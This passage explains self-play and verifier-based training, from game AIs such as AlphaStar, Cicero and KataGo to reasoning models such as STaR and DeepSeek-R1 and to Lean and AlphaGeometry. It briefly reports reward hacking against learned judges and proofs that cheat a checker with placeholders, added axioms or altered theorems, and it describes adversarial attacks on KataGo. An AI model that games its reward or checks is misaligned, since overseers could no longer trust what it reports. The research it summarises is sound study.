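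Fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, avoids this by training each new version against the average of all earlier ones. The second version still answers rock with paper. The third faces an opponent that plays rock and paper equally often, so its best reply is paper again, which wins half the games and draws the rest. The fourth faces one part rock to two parts paper, against which paper and scissors do equally well. If we break such ties by switching to the new move, the first 12 versions are 4 rocks, 5 papers and 3 scissors, and the best reply to that mixture gains only 1/12 of a point per game. After 300 versions, the counts are 100, 101 and 99, and the gain falls to 1/300.

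The mixture approaches the safe strategy, although each version still plays a single move. Getting the guarantee requires either picking a version at random for each game or training a network to imitate the versions' average. Keeping old opponents in training is a common approximation of this, and both video-game programs below use it.

### Where human knowledge came back

In the video game StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time. A match between two players is zero-sum, so the minimax argument applies, but players see only part of the map and a game takes thousands of actions. A program playing at random is very unlikely to find a workable plan. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) therefore first trained DeepMind's AlphaStar to imitate 971,000 recorded games by human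 players in the top 22%. Imitation alone put it above 84% of ranked players.

Human games continued to shape AlphaStar during reinforcement learning. The training penalised it for moving too far from the policy it had learned by imitating humans, and sometimes rewarded it for following the order in which a human player had built structures and units. The team trained a league of agents to prevent cycles. The main agents played against themselves and past members of the league, especially those that were hard to beat, while exploiter agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others. After 44 days, AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players with each of the game's three races.

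OpenAI Five learned Dota 2, a video game between two teams of five, without human games. Learning from wins and losses alone was difficult because a match lasts about 45 minutes and gives only one result for some 20,000 decisions by each player. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, added smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. A win earned 5 points, the death of a player's character subtracted 1, and gold and experience added small fractions of a point. People familiar with the game chose these events and weights. The researchers subtracted the opponents' average reward from each side's own, which kept the game zero-sum.

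Hand-written scripts also decided which items to buy and in what order to learn abilities, and the system played with only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Self-play supplied the demonstrations, though people wrote part of the judgements of its play. The system played 80% of its training games against its latest version and 20% against older ones. In April 2019, after ten months of training, it beat the world champions, OG, two games to none. It then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

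In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe, writing their orders in secret and revealing them all at once. Players usually need help from others to get far. With more than two players, the minimax guarantee no longer holds, and a game can have several equilibria whose strategies do not work together. For example, drivers can all keep left or all keep right, but a driver who has practised only with copies of herself has no way to learn which side other people use.

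*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (2020) trained an agent on human games from the website webDiplomacy and added a search for equilibrium play. The agent ranked in the top 2% of the site's players at no-press Diplomacy, in which players cannot talk. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) then tried training an agent without human games. That agent, DORA, became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy, as the minimax argument suggests it might.

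In the seven-player game, DORA's performance depended on the other players. When one agent trained on human data joined six copies of DORA, it lost by a wide margin. When one DORA joined six agents trained on human data, it did no better than average, scoring about a seventh of the total. DORA had apparently learned an equilibrium far from human conventions. An earlier self-play agent had shown a similar pattern, doing better among other self-play agents but worse among agents that imitated people.

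A later method anchors self-play to human behaviour. First, a network learns from human games to predict what people would do, which gives a policy τ. The program then looks for a policy π that scores well on

u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

Here u(π) is the expected payoff, KL measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how strongly that departure is penalized. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary self-play, and a very large λ gives imitation. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) used this penalty throughout self-play training. Two versions of its agent entered a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Both had a higher average score than anyone else who played more than two games.

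Full Diplomacy also includes private negotiation, so a program has to share human players' language as well as their other conventions. Meta's Cicero combined an anchored planner with a language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022) reports that Cicero played 40 games in an online league, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

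In StarCraft, human games helped the program find good strategies that it might in principle have found by itself. In Diplomacy, many ways of playing can work, and the program used human games to learn which ones the other players would expect, because the rules do not specify this.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

KataGo, the efficient Go program from the previous section, became superhuman but turned out to have a weakness that amateurs can understand. Go has the exact rules and two-player structure that self-play needs, so a program trained this way should be hard to exploit. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) states the usual expectation that, with enough computation and a large enough network, self-play in chess or Go explores the game sufficiently to become superhuman.

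In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, researchers found a weakness in KataGo by training an adversary program in games against a fixed copy of it. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, but it could not see or change the network's weights. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo.

In its main strategy, the cyclic attack, the adversary leads KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring. KataGo often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture. With 4,096 simulations per move, KataGo is far stronger than any human, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. With 10 million simulations per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

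The adversary beats KataGo but is otherwise a poor player and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Some researchers had expected such rock-paper-scissors cycles to become rare at this level of play. Two other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of the researchers on the project, a strong Go player, learned the attack from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help.

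From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written cyclic positions. This stopped the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a later network using just 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 simulations per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested newer KataGo networks and two further defences. One defence alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer, which processes the board differently, in case the original design caused the vulnerability. New attackers were able to beat all of these systems.

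| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
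| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attack on the nine-round defender won only 4% of games once the defender used 4,096 simulations. The December 2023 network lost 27% of games to the retrained cyclic attack at 65,536 simulations, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The April 2025 version of Tseng and colleagues' study still concludes that none of the defences withstands an attacker that can adapt to it.

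Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because the transformer had it too. A program that plays only against itself may rarely explore certain positions. The minimax guarantee requires a strategy to hold up against every possible reply, but self-play mostly tests the replies that the program itself would consider. KataGo evidently had not learned to judge large rings of stones after more than 15,000 GPU-days of training. The gap was in the tasks, one of the four parts of a training set. The verifier was sound, because the rules of Go would have given the right result whenever such a position was played out.

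Even a position that appears in the data can have a misleading label. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) compared the results of self-play and perfect play. It found positions where the player to move should have lost but won because the opponent, which used the same network, missed the win. Training on those results teaches the network to rate lost positions as good.

Correcting such a misjudgement also takes time. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, posting as lightvector, said that a newer network had improved mostly in positions a few moves before the ring is captured, and that it would take several more generations of networks for the improvement to reach earlier positions, where the ring can still be saved.

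Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually close the gap, but finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They also suggest training a varied population of players, as AlphaStar did. KataGo's developer has relied partly on people, adding new cyclic positions to the starting positions for self-play as Go players online found them. The share of games that begin from such positions grew to a few tenths of a percent.

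## Reasoning traces written by the model and filtered by known answers

A language model can learn from mathematics questions with known answers in much the same way as a Go program learns from finished games. The model writes its own reasoning traces, the step-by-step text before each final answer. The answer key shows whether an attempt succeeded, as the rules of Go determine who won. Traces written by people are expensive because someone who knows the subject has to write out every step. Answers are much cheaper, and exams and contests have already produced large numbers of them.

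### Sampling and checking

The methods for doing this share one loop:

1. Sample: the model writes several traces for each question, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. Check: a program compares the final answer of each trace with the known answer.
3. Train: the model becomes more likely to write traces like those that ended correctly.
4. Repeat: the improved model writes the next set of traces.

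This is expert iteration with sampling and checking in place of the tree search. How much the loop has to work with depends on how often the model already succeeds. If it answers a question correctly with probability p on each try, the chance of at least one correct trace in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.05 and k = 64, this is 1 − 0.95^64, or about 96%. So a model that is wrong 19 times out of 20 will nearly always produce at least one correct trace to learn from, and about three on average. At p = 0.001 the chance drops to 6%, and at p = 0 it is zero for any k.

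Pass@k is the share of questions that a model answers correctly at least once in k tries, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

### STaR

*STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), described an early version of the loop, using GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. One test used CommonsenseQA, a collection of five-option questions about everyday life. The researchers put ten worked examples, slightly corrected from earlier research, before each of the 9,741 training questions so that GPT-J would imitate their form. They kept the traces that reached the right answer, trained the original GPT-J on them, and used the resulting model to write the next set.

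Questions that the model never answers correctly never enter the training data, so the loop eventually stops making progress. Zelikman and colleagues tried to get around this with a step they called rationalization. For each question the model had failed, they marked the correct answer in the prompt and asked the model to justify it. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out. With "grocery cart" marked correct, the model only has to explain why a cart fits. The researchers then removed the hint and trained the model on the trace as if it had found the answer unaided. The ordinary loop samples a trace r from p(r | x), the probability of r given the question x. Rationalization samples it from p(r | x, y), which is also conditioned on the correct answer y, and this makes traces that end in y far more common.

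| How GPT-J answered | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples in the prompt, no training | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Trained on answers without reasoning | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, reached 73.0% on CommonsenseQA after training on the answers alone. Rationalization made little difference on GSM8K, where the model's correct traces covered less than 30% of the training questions.

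In a third test, a program supplied addition problems and their answers. Before training, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit problems right and almost none of the longer ones. After one round with rationalization, it got 32% of the two-digit problems right. After 16 rounds, its accuracy on one- to five-digit problems was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for training on answers alone.

The method had two limits that still apply to its successors. The model must do better than chance in the first round, and GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition. Many poor traces also pass the filter when questions are easy to guess, such as those with only two options.

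### ReST-EM

*Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) applied the loop to harder questions and to larger models, Google's PaLM 2 family. The questions were 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset and 2,342 introductory programming problems from APPS. The model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and 64 to each programming problem. The researchers filtered these using an answer key or test cases, and kept at most ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate.

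They called the method ReST-EM because it is a form of expectation-maximization, a statistical procedure that alternates between estimating something hidden and refitting a model to the estimate. Let p(y | x) be the model's probability of writing solution y to question x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the solution is correct and 0 if it is not. The model's chance of success is then Σ p(y | x) r(x, y), summed over all solutions. For any other distribution q over solutions,

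log Σ p(y | x) r(x, y) ≥ E_q[log r(x, y)] − KL(q ‖ p)

where KL again measures how far one distribution departs from another. The expectation step keeps the model fixed and chooses the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible. That q is the model's own distribution with the wrong solutions removed and the rest scaled up to total 1. The maximization step keeps q fixed and adjusts the model to increase E_q[log p(y | x)], which is ordinary training on the filtered solutions. Neither step can lower the right-hand side.

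Suppose the model gives one correct solution a probability of 0.04, another 0.01, and wrong solutions the remaining 0.95. The expectation step turns these into 0.8, 0.2 and 0. A model that matched this target exactly would always get the question right, but it would still produce the first solution four times as often as the second. A correct solution that started with probability 0 would stay at 0. In practice the model trains on a few samples from each of thousands of questions, so it moves only part of the way toward the target, and further rounds can help.

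After three rounds, the larger PaLM 2 model scored 41.9% on MATH, a gain of 6.3 points. A single round with three times as many solutions per question gave 40.3%. The second round worsened results on the programming problems, probably because the model had begun to overfit a small set of questions.

Singh and colleagues also compared training on the model's solutions with training on human ones. Using about 5,000 MATH questions, they trained one copy of the model on a human-written solution to each question and another copy on one of the model's own correct solutions to each. The copy trained on the model's solutions did better on the test. The researchers suspect that a model learns more easily from text similar to what it already tends to write. Their method still needed people to collect problems for each new kind of task and a way to score the answers.

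### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

In each round, STaR and ReST-EM build a new dataset and train the original model on it. Most current systems instead update the model continually, using its latest traces. In this method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model receives a reward when an automatic check finds its answer correct. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used RLVR to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

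Training began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to this model, without first training it on worked solutions. A short template had the model write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. Fixed rules gave an accuracy reward if the final answer matched the key or the program passed its tests, and a format reward if the model used the tags. The team avoided using neural networks as judges because, over long training, a model tends to learn responses that such a judge scores highly but that are no better, a problem known as reward hacking.

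The update rule is called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes 16 traces, which earn rewards r₁ to r₁₆, and each trace receives an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Leaving the format reward aside, suppose 4 of the 16 traces are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct trace gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes the correct traces more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If only one trace is correct, its advantage is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the question contributes nothing to that step.

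The earlier standard method, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from an unfinished trace. This is expensive, and it is hard to do well when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average instead. The training objective is the average over the group of

min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here ρᵢ is the probability of trace i under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. The clipping removes the incentive to change that probability too much in one update. The last term penalises distance from a reference model, much as the Diplomacy programs stayed close to human play. But DeepSeek replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could gradually move far from where it started.

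The run had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and about 16 traces per question, for a total of about 5.3 million traces. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run produced a similar number of games. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. During training, the traces grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and the model more often checked its work or tried another approach.

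Nobody showed the model how to do this during reinforcement learning, but Guo and colleagues say its pretraining corpus included so much mathematics and code that the base model had already seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. The corpus consisted of web pages and e-books. Some of the pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from those too.

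### Human work in the full DeepSeek-R1

R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the model it offered to the public, the team returned to using human input. It collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero answer them, and kept the traces that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of these in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more traces in the same style, and people checked the results. The team trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on this material before starting reinforcement learning.

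Later stages added data for writing and other general tasks, along with two reward models. The team trained the helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs of responses that another DeepSeek model had compared, and the safety model on 106,000 responses labelled safe or unsafe. It used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 steps of the final stage, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

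Training on the rewritten traces at first made the model worse at mathematics, with an AIME score of 59.0% compared with R1-Zero's 77.9%. The team attributes the drop to the small size of the rewritten set. Further training raised the score to 79.8%. Over the same stages, the score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests responses to general instructions, rose from 24.7 to 87.6. The additional data mostly improved what R1-Zero had been bad at and left mathematics performance about the same.

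The reasoning part of the training used 26,000 questions in mathematics, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic, plus 17,000 programming-contest problems and 8,000 software bugs to fix. Programs generated some of the logic puzzles, but the mathematics came from exams and contests and the bugs from real projects on GitHub. Checking the answers also sometimes required other people's solutions. For more than 7,000 contest problems the official test cases were not public, so the team had a model write candidate tests. It discarded tests that rejected correct programs submitted to the contest sites, then selected those that caught incorrect submissions.

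| System | Tasks | Worked solutions after pretraining | Judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, on CommonsenseQA | 9,741 existing questions | Ten, in the prompt | Answer key |
| ReST-EM | 9,842 existing problems | A few, in the prompt | Answer key or test cases |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic | None | Answer key or test cases |
| DeepSeek-R1 | The same kinds, plus general requests | Thousands, written by R1-Zero and edited by people and a model | Answer key, test cases and two learned judges |

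These methods replace most or all of the human-written worked solutions, which are the slowest part of a dataset to write in a subject like mathematics. They still need questions, answer keys, and a base model whose pretraining lets it produce correct traces often enough to find them. In some later systems, the model also writes the questions.

### Search records from board games

R1-Zero samples its traces without the kind of lookahead search AlphaGo Zero uses. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, add search by using game-playing programs. They train a separate expert for each of four small games, including Connect Four and a simplified Othello, using self-play and an algorithm related to MuZero. Each expert then plays against itself, running 50 simulations before each recorded move. For each position, the researchers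 save the chosen move, an alternative, a likely reply from the opponent and the values the search assigned. They check every line of play by replaying it under the game's rules, then turn it into text that compares the moves and names the best one.

A language model can imitate this text directly, but it learned more from on-policy self-distillation. In this method, the model writes its own answer to a position, while a frozen copy of the model also sees the expert's text. At each token, training moves the model's probabilities towards those of the copy. The corpus has about 15,600 examples, all about board games, so it requires no mathematics questions and no answer key. The researchers tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks. As a control, they repeated the training with moves from a simple hand-written program that does no search.

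| Model | Average before training | After training on the rule-based program | After training on search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.1 | 33.9 | 36.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning off | 48.3 | 51.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, long reasoning on | 74.9 | 74.9 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 19.3 | 19.2 |

For the smallest model, 9.8 of the 12.5 points came from training that involved no search. Some of this may have little to do with reasoning, because Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model and practice at answering in a required format could by itself raise its scores. Search added 2.7 points over the control for this model and close to nothing for the others. Training with search raised the small model's win rate in games it had not trained on from 15% to 45%, compared with 35% for the control, so search seems to have helped more with games than with mathematics.

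### Right answers reached by wrong reasoning

Filtering by the final answer keeps every trace that ends correctly, including lucky guesses. Suppose a model reasons its way to the right answer on a four-option question 10% of the time and otherwise guesses. It will be right in 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 32.5% of its traces, and more than two-thirds of the traces that pass the filter will be lucky guesses. If the answer is instead a whole number below 1,000, lucky guesses will make up less than 1% of the traces that pass. DeepSeek's science questions were all multiple choice, with four to eight options.

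Zelikman and colleagues found many traces on CommonsenseQA that reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning. Often the model stated that the answer must have the property named in the question, asserted that its chosen option had that property, and concluded that the option was correct. They also found that sampling with more randomness to get more correct answers was counterproductive. On addition problems, so many right answers with wrong working passed the filter that the model's working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. Rationalization carries a similar risk because the model is shown the correct answer before it writes its reasoning. Singh and colleagues left it out because in early trials it produced many more correct answers with faulty reasoning.

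The answer key may also be wrong or arbitrary. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might have been while he waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, and the key accepts only the train station.

Reinforcement learning has the same weakness. GRPO gives every token in a trace the same advantage, so a mistaken step in a successful trace gets as much credit as the step that solved the problem. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this as one of two fundamental limits of RLVR. The other is that a group with no correct trace provides no signal. Training on many varied questions should correct some of these errors, because a faulty method that works on one question will usually fail on others. Varied questions cannot help when the reasoning is itself the answer, as in a mathematical proof. DeepSeek left proofs out of its training questions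 because they are hard to verify.

### Does the training add ability?

If a model can only reinforce traces it already produces, its pretraining may limit what it can learn this way. The human text in the pretraining corpus would then matter more than R1-Zero's results suggest. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving base models and their RLVR-trained versions many tries at each question. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with tens or hundreds of tries in mathematics, programming and questions about images. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 tries than its trained version did.

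Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of its tries and problem B in 2%, and training changes these to 90% and 0%. Average accuracy rises from 11% to 45%. But in 256 tries the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will only ever solve A. A model could lose B in this way because a problem it rarely solves seldom provides a signal. Yue and colleagues sampled eight traces per question in their own training runs, and at a success rate of 2% only 15% of such groups contain a correct trace. Meanwhile, updates for other questions keep changing the same weights. In one of their runs, accuracy on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share solved within 256 tries steadily fell. (Why such training makes a model's answers less varied is a subject for a later section.)

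Two further findings support this reading. A base model could solve nearly all the AIME problems that its trained version could. The base model also gave the trained model's traces about as high a probability as its own most likely traces, though this test covered only two problems. By contrast, training on traces from a stronger model raised the share of problems solved, whether the model had few tries or many.

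One objection is that a base model with hundreds of tries may reach some answers by luck. Yue and colleagues checked traces by hand for the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound trace for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the counts were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6. These samples are small, but the programming results agree with them, and it is nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) cite two studies by other researchers as more favourable to RLVR. Those studies counted a problem as solved only when the reasoning was also right.

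Another reply is that the training runs were too short. Cai and colleagues cite work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning extended the range of problems a model could solve. Yue and colleagues' main experiments used models of up to 32 billion parameters, and one of their programming models had trained for 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for the far larger R1-Zero. When they increased traces per question from 8 to 32, the trained model, given many tries, did slightly better than before but still worse than its base model. They left open whether much more training would change the result.

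Longer training could plausibly help because a model that learns to solve somewhat harder problems will begin to produce occasional correct traces for even harder ones. STaR's addition experiment followed this pattern when run without rationalization: the model generally learned sums of each length only after it had mastered the length below. With rationalization and further training on longer sums, the model also solved many nine- and ten-digit sums, lengths it had never seen. But adding longer numbers repeats a procedure that the worked examples had already shown, so this is weak evidence that a model can discover new methods. ReST-EM is another partial exception to Yue and colleagues' pattern, since its trained model beat the base model at every number of tries that Singh and colleagues tested.

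Cai and colleagues did extend the range of problems that models could solve, but they used a teacher model to do it. They sampled 256 answers to each question to find those a model could rarely or never solve. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 of these questions, trained the model on the teacher's solutions, and then returned to ordinary RLVR. Across five models, the average share of problems solved within 256 tries rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, whereas ordinary RLVR alone lowered it by 0.5 points. The result fits Yue and colleagues' account quite well, since the new material came from the teacher, but it also suggests that a few dozen well-chosen problems may be enough.

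The disagreement is partly about what counts as something a model can already do. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, a language model would write every correct solution given enough tries, because it gives almost any text some tiny probability. Their claim is about practical numbers of tries, up to about a thousand. If training made a model reliably produce a solution that it used to produce once in a billion tries, it would for practical purposes have added an ability. But the model would first have to produce that solution during training, because, as *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, training on a model's own traces can reinforce only those that the current model produces.

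The newest work has tried to get the same gains without training. One method, published in 2025, samples from the base model's distribution raised to a power, p^α. This sharpening makes the more likely traces more likely still. With α = 4, a trace that was three times as probable as another becomes 81 times as probable. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the method came close to the results of GRPO, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026). Since the method needs no answer key, the base model's most likely traces on such problems must often be right already. The same paper cites later findings that sharpening can make majority voting less accurate, and that picking the best of several ordinary samples recovers most of sharpening's gains. It says the question of new abilities is still debated. Its experiments intervene on a base model as it works through hard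 competition problems, to measure how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from a trace's opening tokens and how much from later ones. Its subtitle, *A Few Decisions the Base Model Would Not Make*, places the paper between the two camps.

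## Formal proof, where a program checks every answer

A proof assistant is a program that can check mathematical proofs, which an answer key cannot do. The proofs must be written in a formal language, where every statement and step has one exact meaning. Most recent systems use the proof assistant Lean with Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people have written in Lean over many years. Kripner and Straka (2026), in *NanoProof*, count more than 124,000 definitions and 255,000 proofs in Mathlib.

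Here is a short theorem in Lean, with the statement on the first line and the proof on the second:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

P and Q stand for any two propositions, and h is a proof that both are true. The theorem is that Q and P are both true, and the second line proves it by taking the two halves of h in reverse order. If someone wrote ⟨h.1, h.2⟩ instead, Lean would reject the proof, because the first half of h proves P where the theorem requires a proof of Q.

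Longer proofs are tedious to write this way, so people use tactics, which are commands that each change the list of goals still to be proved. One tactic might split a goal into two cases, and another might simplify an equation. The tactics assemble a complete proof like the one above. Lean's kernel, the part of the program that accepts or rejects proofs, then checks the result, so a faulty tactic can waste time but cannot make a false theorem pass.

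### What the kernel certifies

For training, the kernel is close to an ideal verifier. It needs no reference solution, so it can check a proof of something nobody has proved before. It also rejects lucky guesses with faulty working, which can pass an answer key, because it checks that every step follows. The kernel can also check proofs about computer programs, which the next section covers.

The software around the kernel is less dependable. Kripner and Straka found that Lean REPL, a tool that lets other programs send commands to Lean, had accepted invalid proofs. They now export every proof as a separate Lean file and check it again. Lean also has a placeholder called "sorry" that stands in for a missing piece of a proof. The prover in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) rejects proofs that contain this placeholder or add axioms. A second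 language model then checks that the theorem hasn't been changed and looks for subtler tricks.

A more basic limit is that the kernel checks only that a proof proves the statement as written, not whether the statement is worth proving or matches the intended problem. Suppose a typing error makes a problem assume that a whole number n is both greater than 5 and less than 3. No such number exists, and contradictory assumptions imply any conclusion, so Lean will correctly accept a proof of whatever the problem asks. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, found errors of this kind in MiniF2F, a standard test set of 488 problems, mostly from school competitions. They also found statements that were false, and corrected the set before using it.

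### AlphaGeometry's random figures

Formal proofs are scarce because somebody has to translate each one into a formal language, and olympiad geometry had hardly any. AlphaGeometry, from Google DeepMind, makes its own. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how it generates a theorem and its proof together:

1. Draw: a program builds a random figure one object at a time, using constructions such as "take the midpoint". Adding objects one by one keeps the figure from contradicting itself.
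2. Deduce: a symbolic engine, which applies fixed rules of geometry and algebra, derives every fact it can about the figure.
3. Trace back: for each of these facts, the program works backwards to find a minimal set of premises that the derivation needed. The premises, the fact and the steps between them form a theorem with its proof.
4. Separate: if the proof uses a point that the statement of the theorem does not need, the program moves that point out of the premises and into the proof.

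The last step produces auxiliary constructions, the extra points and lines that a solver adds to a figure. For example, to prove that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C, a solver can add D, the midpoint of BC. The line AD splits the triangle into two triangles whose corresponding sides are equal, which proves the claim. Finding such a point is the hard part of many olympiad problems, since there is no limit to the points one could add. The generator doesn't have to search for D, because it starts from a random figure that already contains it. The trace-back then identifies D as a point that the proof needs but that isn't part of the statement.

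The generator ran on 100,000 processors for 72 hours and produced about 500 million examples. Removing duplicates left 100 million, of which 9 million included an auxiliary construction. A language model with only 151 million parameters was trained from scratch on all 100 million, and then again on the 9 million. When AlphaGeometry attempts a new problem, the engine first deduces whatever it can. If that does not reach the goal, the language model proposes a new point, and the two take turns until they find a proof or run out of attempts.

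Trinh and colleagues tested it on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading annual contest for school students.

| Solver | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic procedure and the best earlier solver | 10 |
| Geometric rules and algebra (AlphaGeometry's engine) | 14 |
| The same engine with human-designed rules for adding points | 18 |
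| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

The engine solved 14 problems without any learning, so the language model accounts for the other 11. With a fifth of the training data, AlphaGeometry still solved 21.

The training data contained no human problems or proofs, but people had written the language for describing figures, the list of constructions, the deduction rules, the algebraic procedure and the trace-back. Trinh and colleagues say that another field would need its own version of these parts, and that building a powerful engine takes deep expertise. Wei, Sun and Wang built such an engine for algebraic inequalities in *Proving Olympiad Algebraic Inequalities without Human Demonstrations* (2024). They supplied dozens of standard theorems and transformation rules, and 32 processors generated 191,643 new inequalities in eight hours. Their system solved 10 of 20 olympiad-level problems, and a city's 2024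 olympiad used one of the generated theorems as a question. The system handles only inequalities in three or four variables.

The formal language also determines which problems a system can attempt. *Gold-Medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* describes an extended language that covers 88% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, up from 66%. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of a set of 50 problems from those years after training on 300 million generated examples. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduced InternGeometry, which solved 44 of the same 50 after training on 13,000 examples.

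InternGeometry learned from more than its 13,000 examples, since it started as a pretrained language model with 32 billion parameters. About 7,000 of the examples came from existing problems that a model had translated. The other 6,000 were synthetic problems, which the researchers made harder as InternGeometry improved. Most of the problems it failed to solve involve calculations that its geometry engine can't express.

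### AlphaProof's 80 million statements

AlphaGeometry depends on an engine that takes only minutes to work out nearly everything that follows from a random figure. Most of mathematics has no such engine. AlphaProof, also from DeepMind, instead searches for proofs in Lean, using a loop modelled on AlphaZero's. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain. A tree search tries them in Lean, and the network trains on the proofs it finds.

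Before reinforcement learning, the network trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib. Each step pairs the state of a proof with the tactic a person used next. During reinforcement learning, a tenth of each training batch still came from these human steps.

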